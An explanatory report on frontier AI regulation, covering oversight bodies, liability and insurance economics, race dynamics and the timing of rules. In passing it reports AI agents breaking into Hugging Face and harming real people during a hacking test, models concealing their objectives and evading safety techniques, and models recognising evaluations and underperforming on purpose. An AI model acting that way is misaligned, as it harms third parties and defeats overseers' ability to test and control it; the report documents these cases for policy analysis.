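# Why governments regulate fast-moving frontier AI and work with its developers on testing

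## Frontier AI and the ways governments oversee it

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. In late 2026, the strongest ones available to the public come from the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI also build large models. Chinese firms such as DeepSeek and Z.ai release their models with open weights, meaning anyone can download the numbers that make up the trained model and run it. Governments have begun to make rules for these systems, which change within months, and officials depend on the developers for much of what they know about them.

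Frontier models are also a general-purpose technology, like electricity and the computer. People use them across many sectors, and their makers cannot list the uses in advance. The same model can translate a hospital leaflet, coach a student through algebra, draft a lease and search a bank's software for security holes. Regulators find this last use awkward because an engineer who wants to fix a hole and a thief who wants to exploit it need the same search.

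By late 2026, companies are running frontier models as agents, programs that pursue a goal through many steps and use other software along the way. Some models are very good at hacking. Anthropic called its own Mythos model too dangerous for public release, as Cameron (2026) reported in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*. Developers' control over agents has not kept up with what agents can do. In July an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Government testers have also had trouble controlling agents. In *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the AI Security Institute, which tests models for the British government, described agents that "took sustained action against real people" during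 one of its own hacking tests.

### What counts as frontier

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), an early paper on the subject, defined a frontier model as a highly capable foundation model that could have abilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Developers train foundation models on broad data, and others can adapt them to many tasks. The definition deliberately included models that might prove harmless, because many of the proposed safeguards apply before anyone knows whether a model is dangerous. It excluded a narrow system that only designs toxic molecules, however harmful its output, because the researchers thought more targeted law suited it better. They conceded that their wording was too imprecise for regulators to use, and lawmakers have since set quite different boundaries.

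Article 3 of the European Union's 2024 AI Act defines a "general-purpose AI model" as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that others can build into their own products. Providers of these models have heavier duties if the models carry "systemic risk", which the Act links to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The European Commission describes this as a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models "at any given point in time", so the threshold rises as the technology advances.

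In the United States, Executive Order 14409, which President Donald Trump signed in June 2026, defines a "covered frontier model" solely by whether its cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold. A model that was excellent at guiding someone through making a pathogen but mediocre at hacking would fall outside the American category, though it could fall within the European one.

### The testers and the enforcers

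This report refers often to four government bodies. One is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. In autumn 2026 it was renamed CAISSI to include "Super Intelligence", the president's preferred term for AI. According to NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it is industry's main point of contact in the government, makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests for national security risks. Its staff must also guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

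CAISSI is tiny, with a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report in ABC News. As of early November it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its findings on how safely particular systems performed. A NIST news list still includes draft guidance, under the center's new name, on measuring how much a model adds to what a person could do without it. Public comment on the draft is open until February 2027.

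The National Security Agency (NSA) is the American signals-intelligence service and also protects the government's most sensitive networks. Its director decides which models count as covered frontier models, after consulting other officials.

The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities. It paused its riskiest hacking tests after the August incident with the agents. By 1 October it had resumed most of its evaluations, with live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access.

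The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. It has sole authority to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). It is the only one of the four with a standing legal power to require a developer to provide access to a model. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when that power took effect in August 2026, according to Stan.

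### A ladder of oversight

Oversight can be weak or strong, and the simplest way to rank its forms is by what a developer remains free to refuse.

Under a voluntary commitment, a company makes a public promise, and if it breaks the promise, only its reputation suffers. The current American example is the White House Accord of September 2026, for which President Trump asked the leading companies to do "tremendous self-policing". ABC News reported that as of early November the administration had not explained how it would check on the companies.

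Voluntary testing goes a step further by letting officials try the model themselves. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI examine new models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). Executive Order 14409 added a classified channel, which is also voluntary. Developers can stop taking part, however. In September, UK AISI reportedly failed to get new models from both OpenAI and Anthropic, and it could not require them because its access is voluntary. Kelly (2026) wrote in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one.

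Compulsory disclosure requires companies to share information about a model but leaves them in control of the model itself. Every provider of a general-purpose model in the EU must keep certain documentation for the authorities and publish a summary of its training content, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of systemic-risk models got additional questions. In the United States, disclosure duties come from states such as California.

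Disclosure has an obvious gap because the company writes the documents. A compulsory audit addresses this by requiring an independent outsider to check the developer. Such audits are the least common form of oversight. The law firm Morrison Foerster identified an Illinois law of July 2026 as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, and those audits start only in 2028. In the EU, the Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, but it decides case by case when to do so, which is closer to an inspection than to a regular audit.

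Compulsory access means that the government can demand the model. The European Commission's *Article 92*, part of the AI Act, lets the AI Office evaluate a model when the provider's information is not enough to judge whether the provider complies, or when the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) set out the detailed rules in July 2026. The Commission may ask for source code, the model's weights, the machines that host it, and every level of access that the company's own employees have. It may even make the provider switch off its logs so that the company cannot watch what the testers try. According to the legal publication WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a provider that refuses risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

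The definitions in Article 3 of the EU AI Act leave out models that a developer uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. It is therefore doubtful how far the AI Office could demand access to a model that exists only inside a laboratory. Voluntary testing in the United States and Britain can reach such models, though neither the US federal government nor the UK has a general power to compel access. Bills before Congress would make some pre-release evaluation mandatory, as the Congressional Research Service (2026) notes in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

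The strongest power governments have is to block a model or take it off the market. *Article 93* lets the European Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model "where necessary and appropriate". The July regulation also allows an interim order that keeps a model off the market in urgent cases, where there is a risk of serious damage to health or safety and an initial review suggests an infringement.

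The US government has no equivalent power designed for AI. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) expressly provides that its testing provisions do not authorise a mandatory licence or clearance before release. In June 2026, however, the same administration used export controls to make Anthropic suspend two models. None of the three governments requires developers to obtain a licence before they release a model.

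### American policy from 2023 to 2026

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, on 30 October 2023. It used the Defense Production Act to make developers of the largest models report their safety-test results. NIST, which housed a new AI Safety Institute, also reached agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major models before and after release. Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick remade the institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (NIST, 2025). He had already promised that "we're not going to regulate" AI, according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. The release of Mythos later helped to inspire a draft order on AI safety, according to Cameron. Trump first backed away from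 the draft, then signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order let developers offer the government covered models for up to 30 days before other partners received them. Earlier drafts had set 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The White House completed the testing framework by early August, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, but had still not published it on 10 September, when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

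Cameron called this a fundamental shift away from a hands-off approach. The Congressional Research Service saw more continuity, since the government was still relying mainly on voluntary tests and partnerships. The Research Service seems right about legal force, because developers could still decline to take part in July 2026, as they could in 2025. But the government had become more eager to look inside models early, and its reason for looking had changed. The Research Service describes an apparent move from safety, in the sense of building human values into AI, to security against threats such as cyberattacks.

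The EU adopted the AI Act in June 2024 but could not enforce its rules on general-purpose models until August 2026, more than two years later. By contrast, Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model on 16 June 2026 and GLM-5.3 less than two months later, on 14 August, according to NIST's news list. This difference in speed raises the question of why governments regulate a technology that may change before their rules take effect.

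Governments work with the companies that their rules will bind because those companies build the models, employ many of the people who understand them and, wherever testing is voluntary, decide whether it happens. Developers have been involved in the debate over regulation since it began. Staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft contributed to Anderljung and colleagues' paper, which concluded that self-regulation would probably not protect the public well enough.

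## Why companies' incentives can leave the public with too much risk

Self-regulation can fail even when a company's managers are careful and honest. An accident with a frontier model could hurt people who are neither customers nor shareholders, and a company that weighs only its own gains and losses ignores that harm. Economists call such harm an externality, and factory smoke is the usual example. If a criminal uses a model to shut down a hospital's computers, much of the harm falls on patients, most of whom have never dealt with the developer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by an international group of experts, concludes that companies may therefore invest too little in preventing harm.

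### A safety test that a company would skip

Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer is about to release a model with a 1 percent chance of causing a $20 billion accident. Extra testing would cost $50 million and cut the chance to 0.5 percent. That would lower society's expected loss by 0.5 percent of $20 billion, or $100 million, which is twice the cost of the testing. But suppose the developer can lose at most $2 billion, because it would then be bankrupt and the courts would have nothing left to take. The testing would lower the developer's own expected loss by only $10 million, so it skips the testing.

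Lawyers call this the judgment-proof problem. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyzes it for accidents in general. Someone with $30,000 treats a possible $100,000 judgment the same as a possible $30,000 one, and so takes too little care and takes up too many risky activities.

The answer depends on how much the developer has to lose and how much the test would reduce the risk. The table shows the expected loss that the $50 million test would avoid.

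| Cut in the chance of an accident | Developer with $2 billion at stake | Developer with $10 billion at stake | Society, with $20 billion at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percentage points | $2 million | $10 million | $20 million |
| 0.5 percentage points | $10 million | $50 million | $100 million |
| 3 percentage points | $60 million | $300 million | $600 million |

The poorer developer and society disagree about the test only when it cuts the probability of an accident by between 0.25 and 2.5 percentage points. With a smaller cut, such as 0.1 points, the test is a waste of money for everyone, and with a larger one, such as 3 points, even the poorer developer would pay for it without prompting. Nobody knows the probability of a frontier AI accident well enough to say confidently where a real test would fall, so the example shows that a gap is possible but not how large it is.

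### How far lawsuits close the gap

The law already makes people pay for harm they cause, but the incentive this gives developers depends on the form of liability. Under strict liability, a developer pays for any harm it causes. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it failed to take proper care, and Shavell found that this gives a stronger incentive. If a court would count the extra test as proper care, a developer that ran it would owe nothing, while one that skipped it would face the full 1 percent chance of ruin. The test would then be worth running for any developer with more than $5 billion at stake, compared with $10 billion under strict liability. However, the court would have to know which tests a careful developer would have run, and standards for frontier models are still new.

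Victims also have to win in court, and tracing a cyberattack to one company's model could be hard. Under strict liability, a developer that could pay the whole $20 billion would still skip the test if it thought victims had less than an even chance of winning.

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Shavell identified four factors that determine whether liability or regulation works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay, whether victims are likely to sue, and what each system costs to run. Frontier AI developers understand their models better than officials do, which favours liability. But at least for the largest accidents, developers may be unable to pay and victims may be unable to sue successfully, which favours regulation. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), Shavell concluded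 that using both is generally better than relying on either alone.

The bankruptcy of Character.AI, a chatbot company, shows how a company's finances can limit how much people can recover by suing it. Families had sued Character.AI, claiming that their teenage children died by suicide or harmed themselves after using its platform, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). The company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 with more than $50 million in debt and an opening offer of $20 million from Disney, as Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reported. Lawsuits were only part of the company's trouble. In a court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), it listed its high costs before "potential litigation related liabilities."

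*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) found that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could clearly survive a $20 billion judgment. Many start-ups could not, and the survival of OpenAI and Anthropic would have depended on their investors' willingness to keep backing them. Trout put Anthropic's value at about $60 billion, but by June 2026 the company was a candidate to list at more than $1 trillion, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). It had also agreed to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement in 2025 and kept growing, as Shaping Tomorrow's *The Underwriting Brake* (2026) notes. A $2 billion limit therefore poorly describes the leading American companies, though it may fit smaller developers. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, had expected limited assets to be the industry's main problem and was surprised to conclude that competition mattered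 at least as much.

### Races and shared research

If the developer in the example had enough money to pay for the whole accident, the test would save it $100 million and cost $50 million, so it should run the test. But if testing also delayed the release by a month and let a rival take customers worth $60 million in profit, the total cost would rise to $110 million, and the developer would skip the test again. Society loses little when a customer buys from one company instead of another, so the test would still be worthwhile for society.

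*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) describes how competition can lead each company to cut its spending on safety to keep its place. Its rivals then do the same, and the race can continue until winning is barely worth the risk. Anthropic acknowledged this pressure in October 2026, when it told prospective investors that holding back a model for more testing could hurt its competitive position, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

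Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, built a mathematical model of such a race. Three laboratories choose how much computing power to spend on making their systems more capable. A catastrophe at any one of them would destroy what all three have at stake, but each counts only its own loss, and arriving early improves its odds of winning the market. In the model, the laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field, compared with 69 months under a common rule. If one laboratory slows down alone, the others slow only part of the way, and most of the benefit is lost. The common rule maximises the laboratories' joint payoff and ignores harm to everyone else, so the laboratories themselves would be better off under it, but none of them can impose it alone.

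The 18 and 69 months are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months from another group's scenario, assumed that racing laboratories put half their computing power into research, and then set the strength of the rivalry so that they would choose that share. The model helps explain how the incentives interact, but it cannot be used to measure how strong they are in practice.

Competition can also improve safety. Trout points out that users dislike chatbots that invent facts, so a company that fixes the fault wins customers. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) modelled a supply chain in which several firms build products on one company's language model. Competition generally led those firms to spend more on safety than would have maximised the industry's profits. The company supplying the language model could still spend too little, because it did not receive the full value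 of its safety work. Frontier developers are in that position whenever other businesses build on their models.

Companies may also spend too little on safety research because competitors can copy the results. Suppose one of three developers could discover a testing method that would save each of them $100 million in expected losses. The method is worth $300 million to the industry, but if the other two can copy it for free, the developer will spend at most $100 million to find it. Trout argues that this particularly discourages exploratory research, which is expensive to start and can easily be copied.

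The evidence that developers underinvest in safety is weaker than the theory. Trout cites press reports of companies rushing tests for dangerous capabilities, and a survey in which 70 percent of machine-learning researchers wanted safety research to have higher priority. The survey measures opinion, not spending. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the previous edition of the experts' review, found a lack of direct studies of safety investment in the AI market and based its concern on economic theory and other industries.

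### Reputation and insurance

A company that causes a disaster will lose customers, and fear of that may make it careful where the courts do not. This pressure is weaker for AI companies because they partly share a reputation. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic listed a serious incident involving any frontier AI, including a competitor's, among the risks to its own business. A careless developer therefore gets some protection from its rivals' good conduct, and its rivals bear part of the damage when it causes an incident.

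Trout draws a comparison with nuclear power. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American plant owners realised that one bad operator could ruin them all. They set up a body to inspect each other's plants, which Trout considers an unusually effective case of self-regulation. But the industry set it up only after the accident, and the body worked alongside a federal regulator that could revoke licences. Concern for the industry's reputation also led other plant owners to press for a settlement when the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer and damaging facts began to emerge.

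Insurance looks more promising, because an insurer that must pay for accidents has reason to inspect its clients and charge the careless ones more. Shavell's 1986 paper explains that a company might not buy it because part of the premium pays for losses the company could otherwise escape through bankruptcy. A government could make insurance compulsory. In *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, Shavell (2005) found that this tends to make companies more careful when insurers can observe how careful they are, and less careful when insurers cannot.

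Companies can buy little insurance against catastrophes. Trout estimates that no company can assemble more than about $20 billion of cover, and ordinary policies exclude warlike acts and failures of critical infrastructure. Insurers have recently been pulling back from smaller AI risks too. Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers asked American state regulators to let them exclude AI damage from general liability policies, and the regulators approved more than 80 percent of the requests, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors that "no single insurer" might be able to cover a catastrophic incident, and that the whole industry might not be able to either.

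Supporters of insurance mostly accept that it needs help from the state. Trout wants the law to require large developers to insure against catastrophe, preferably through a company they own jointly. In *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, the Washington think tank CSIS proposes a federal backstop for losses too large for private insurers. Both proposals start with a government rule and would use insurers as inspectors.

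### The 2023 argument and later events

In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues argued for regulating frontier AI because of the risks future models might pose. They thought the models then in use did not yet appear to pose severe risks to public safety. They based their case on three problems particular to frontier AI.

Dangerous abilities could appear unexpectedly and go unnoticed. Nobody can test a general-purpose model on every task, and users may improve it after release by giving it new tools or asking it to reason step by step. Safeguards could also fail after release, because users would keep looking for ways around them. And abilities could spread quickly. Meta gave its LLaMA model a limited release to researchers in 2023, and within a week people had posted it on several websites. Stanford researchers then spent less than $600 adapting it to imitate ChatGPT.

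Their worry about control has held up best. The break-in at Hugging Face and the British hacking test that got out of hand are stronger evidence that agents are hard to contain than that they have hidden abilities, since the British testers were already looking for hacking skill. Anthropic's filing is better evidence of abilities that testers could miss. In it, the company disclosed that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result".

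Anthropic told investors that attackers had already used AI to find vulnerabilities, write malicious software and avoid detection. These attacks show that the harm reaches people outside the AI companies. They do not by themselves prove that the leading companies' protections failed, because some attackers may have used models with few safeguards.

The evidence on how quickly comparable models will spread to other companies is more mixed. Anthropic predicted in June 2026 that many companies might have models comparable to its Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and might release them without similar safeguards, according to *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026). Anthropic has a commercial interest in portraying its safeguards as rare, and those 6 to 12 months have only just begun. Z.ai's two open-weight releases in the summer of 2026 show that such developers work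 quickly, but not how close their models are to the leading ones.

### Security, accountability and trust

Some reasons for regulating, such as a government's duty to protect its country, do not depend on a market failure. Regulation Tomorrow's *Silent AI risks finally make some noise* (2026) describes a letter in which Australia's financial-markets regulator warned that frontier AI drastically lowers the cost of sophisticated cyberattacks. Hacking is already a crime, but criminal law mainly deters people whom the police can find, and Anderljung and colleagues observed that criminals and hostile governments are harder to regulate than companies. A developer's safeguards can stop an attack before it starts. Security can also be an argument against strict rules, because a government that fears falling behind another country may not want to slow its own companies.

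The democratic argument concerns who decides how much risk the public faces. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent, according to Nolan. The people who would bear that risk did not choose Amodei and cannot remove him, even if he believes, perhaps rightly, that the world is safer with Anthropic in the race. Trout notes that when developers each decide alone whether a system is safe, more developers mean a greater chance that one of them is badly wrong, even if they all mean well.

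Bystanders also have a weaker claim to information than investors do. Anthropic's filing gave 93 of its 335 pages to risks to the business, because securities law requires such disclosure. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complained that it offered little about risks to the public and called for a second prospectus. The objection I find hardest to answer—

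that an elected government may choose light rules, as the American one has—limits this argument without defeating it. Accountability requires that the public can learn about the risk and change the policy. It does not require any particular policy.

Public trust is a weaker reason to regulate. Anderljung and colleagues cited American polls in which 52 percent, and later 70 percent, supported official approval of some AI systems before release. Those polls are from 2022 and 2023, and public support does not make a rule effective. Trust is worth having only if someone has checked that the systems are trustworthy, and a rule that reassures people without such checks could leave them worse off.

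### The costs of regulating

Rules can also delay useful models. In the worked example, the test brings society a net gain of $50 million. If it delays a model by a month and users lose more than $50 million in benefits, society is also better off skipping the test. Fifty million dollars is a small sum in this industry. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was about $16.3 billion, according to EconoTimes, or roughly $90 million a day. A delayed release would put only part of that at risk, since older models stay available, and revenue is only a rough guide to public benefit. Still, a slow test needs to reduce risk by more to be justified, unless the harm would be irreversible, because waiting is then more valuable.

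The burden would also be heavier for smaller developers. A $50 million test would cost about 0.3 percent of Anthropic's half-year revenue. For Cohere, whose annualised revenue Trout put at about $100 million in 2025, it would cost half a year's revenue. Requiring such a test could therefore protect the largest companies from competition, even if they never lobbied for it. But exempting smaller developers would remove the rule where the liability argument is strongest, because they are the least likely to be able to pay for the damage from an accident. Anderljung and colleagues suggested that governments subsidise smaller organisations' compliance costs, which would keep the test and shift part of its cost to taxpayers.

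## Whether rapid change is a reason to wait or to act

Regulators of any new technology face a problem of timing. Early on, few people depend on the technology and its makers have not settled on a design, so a government can steer it fairly easily, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, businesses have built around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Scholars call this the Collingridge dilemma, after David Collingridge, who described it in 1980. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, gives the example of nuclear power. Military criteria drove the early choice of technology, and the industry kept to it, although other choices might have been safer and more efficient.

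Rapid change makes the dilemma worse because it leaves a government less time between knowing too little and acting too late. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock discuss the "pacing problem", the tendency of technology to change faster than laws and regulations can follow. They write that earlier transformative technologies took decades to go from breakthrough to widespread use, whereas AI advances within months.

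### How far models move while lawmakers deliberate

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, publishes the best-known measure of their progress. It gives models tasks, mostly software ones, and rates each task by how long it takes a human expert. A model's "50 percent time horizon" is the length of task at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time (METR, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) found that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

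At that rate it doubles 6.7 times during a two-year legislative process, which makes it about a hundred times longer (2^6.7 ≈ 100). A law that describes the models of the day may therefore be badly out of date when it takes effect. During a 30-day review, like the one in the American testing order, the length grows by about 20 percent. The best models elsewhere may improve by that much, but the review doesn't go out of date because the model under review stays the same.

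The hundredfold figure is sensitive to the doubling time. If the horizon doubled every four months, it would grow 64-fold in two years, and if it doubled every six months, 16-fold. The slower pace is close to the long-run trend, which Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, puts at a little less than two doublings a year from 2019 to 2025. The doubling time seems fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty about how long the human experts took and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent. The horizons were much less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could make them wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

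A hundredfold longer horizon is also hard to translate into ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, showed that going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute ones was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold jumps. The measure also mostly covers software tasks. METR (2026) cautioned in January that horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter, and that one leading model's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. AI lags on tasks that need judgment, too. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found that at an 80 percent success rate,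 horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times those in data on real work inside OpenAI and 41 times those inside Google.

A model's time horizon does not measure how dangerous it is. A model with a short horizon can still do harm by correctly answering a single question about growing a pathogen. One that can repair software for a week may be harmless if its developer watches how people use it. Danger also depends on who has the model and how well its possible targets have defended themselves. For lawmakers, the horizon mainly shows how quickly a description of what models can do goes out of date.

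### Releasing now or waiting

An example with invented numbers shows when waiting is the better choice. Suppose a model would bring benefits worth 10 in each of two periods but has a 20 percent chance of being dangerous. If the government allows the release and the model is dangerous, the harm appears in the first period and the government then withdraws the model. If the government waits one period, it learns whether the model is dangerous before anyone uses it.

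Releasing now brings a benefit of 10 in the first period and an 80 percent chance of another 10 in the second, for an expected benefit of 18. The expected harm is 20 percent of the damage a dangerous model would do. Waiting gives up the first period's benefit and leaves an 80 percent chance of 10 in the second, for an expected value of 8.

Suppose the damage is 10 and stops when the government withdraws the model. Releasing now is then worth 18 − 2 = 16, twice as much as waiting. If the damage is permanent and adds up to 100, releasing now is worth 18 − 20 = −2, and waiting is still worth 8. The two choices are equal when the damage is 50. The chance of danger is the same in every case, so a government deciding whether to wait also has to know how bad the damage could get and whether anyone could stop it. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but people who have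 downloaded an open-weight model can keep running it.

Waiting is worth 8 only because the government learns how dangerous the model is. If it learns nothing from a pause, it faces the same gamble later with less to gain, so it should release the model now or never. Never releasing is worth 0, which beats releasing now only if the possible damage exceeds 90. If the possible damage is 60, an informative pause is worth 8 and immediate release 6, but an uninformative pause is worth 0 because the government would not release the model at the end of it.

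Testing before release can do better than either. Suppose a quick test costs 1 and catches every dangerous model without failing any safe one. Safe models then bring benefits in both periods, so testing is worth 80 percent of 20, minus 1, which is 15. Real tests miss some dangerous models, so the table also includes a test that catches only half of them.

| Damage if the model is dangerous | Release now | Wait and learn | Wait and learn nothing | Test that catches all | Test that catches half |
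|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16 | 8 | 8 | 15 | 15 |
| 60 | 6 | 8 | 0 | 15 | 10 |
| 100 | −2 | 8 | 0 | 15 | 6 |

Even the poor test beats both immediate release and an informative pause when the damage is between 20 and 80. Below 20, the model is not dangerous enough to be worth testing. Above 80, the test lets too much harm through, and pausing is better. Much of the argument over whether to slow AI down therefore depends on how good the tests are. A test that wrongly failed safe models would be worth less than the table shows.

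### Learning by waiting and learning by use

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply this reasoning to a whole economy. In their model, each sector decides when to replace an old technology with a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, an outcome the economists call a disaster. If a disaster strikes, some sectors that have adopted the technology cannot switch back, and the damage is greater the more capable the technology has become.

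Society learns how likely a disaster is as time passes without one. In the paper's numerical example, people start by believing there is a 20 percent chance of a disaster, which would arrive after 20 years on average. If 20 years pass without one, Bayes' rule lowers the estimate to about 8 percent, and after 40 years to about 3 percent. The best policy is to adopt the technology first in the sectors where the possible damage is smallest and add others slowly, speeding up only when a disaster looks unlikely.

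Their most surprising result is that a technology that improves faster should eventually spread more slowly if the possible damage is large. One reason is that a short delay loses relatively little when most of the benefits lie far in the future. The other is that permanent damage grows along with the technology. Damage that starts at D a year, grows at rate g and is discounted at rate ρ has a present value of D/(ρ − g). With a discount rate of 4 percent, the present value is about 71 times the first year's damage if the technology improves by 2.6 percent a year, and 500 times if it improves by 3.8 percent. In the example, full adoption takes about 40 years at the slower rate and almost 60 at the faster one.

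The leap from 71 to 500 comes from choosing a growth rate just below the discount rate, so those years shouldn't be read as a timetable. Where the possible damage is small, faster improvement is instead a reason to adopt sooner. The model is more useful for showing how externalities lead businesses to adopt a technology too fast, and sometimes in the wrong order. For example, a social media company might be among the first to adopt AI that spreads disinformation because it could profit from it. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest letting low-risk sectors choose freely while barring high-risk ones from adopting the technology until it has a better record. They add that if regulation could prevent misuse, faster adoption might be better.

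Gans objects in particular to Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption that society learns at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology, which he calls "lab learning". Some harms appear only when people use a product, so a pause delays both those harms and their discovery. In Gans's model, the chance of noticing a danger equals the share of the economy that has adopted the technology. In that model, if society can undo adoption, it should adopt at full scale at once or not at all, as in the earlier example when society learned nothing from a pause.

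When adoption is permanent, it may be best to adopt the technology in only part of the economy. Suppose the technology has the same benefit of 10 and the same 20 percent chance of being dangerous, but a dangerous technology does damage of 40 in each period and can't be withdrawn. Under Gans's assumptions, adopting it everywhere at once is worth 4, and waiting a period is worth 2. Adopting it in two thirds of the economy is worth about 4.7, because society will probably notice a danger while the remaining third can still stay out. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, an article for general readers, Gans (2024) called for more small-scale experiments to find harms, instead of a pause in development.

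How well this reply works depends on the harm. Gans thinks laboratory tests work well when a product behaves in the world much as it did in the test, and badly when people change their behaviour in response to it. A chatbot might discourage students by making exams harder to mark fairly, yet help them over the years by teaching each one individually, and no test before release could show whether the benefit outweighs the harm. But testers can check before release whether a model can break into a bank's computers, whereas finding out through use would mean waiting for a break-in. Governments can therefore consistently require hacking tests before release and still let schools learn through use how the model affects homework.

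Laboratory learning can also be less reliable with frontier models. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) cites evidence that some of them can recognise an evaluation and deliberately underperform on it. A clean result is then weaker evidence of safety, and the test is closer to the one in the table that catches only half.

### The case for leaving the law alone

All of these models assume that a government can find a good rule if it acts at the right moment. Dickinson (2026), a law professor at the University of Nebraska, doubts this. *Law Proofing the Future* argues that inventions from the printing press to ChatGPT have set off the same cycle of wonder, fear and legislation, and that the laws have often done more harm than the inventions.

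Much of the argument is about whether legislators can know enough to write a good rule. They would need to know how people will use a new technology and where it is heading, and in a fast-moving field nobody does. Even specialists struggle to forecast AI progress. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March a new model's horizon was already estimated at about 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours, and Cotra thought the forecast much too low. In November Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours on newer and harder tasks, so the original guess may have been quite good. An expert could not tell after two months whether a forecast was failing, so a legislature has little hope of writing detailed rules that will suit the models of two years later.

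Dickinson also thinks that most of the necessary law exists. Fraud is illegal with or without AI, and people can sue over injuries and broken contracts. Judges apply these general principles to real cases once the facts are known, and the law adapts gradually. A special statute commits everyone to an early guess. Revising formal rules is then so slow and legally risky that agencies turn to guidance and informal enforcement, which are harder for the public to scrutinise. Meanwhile, the rule may have locked in an early design and protected established companies.

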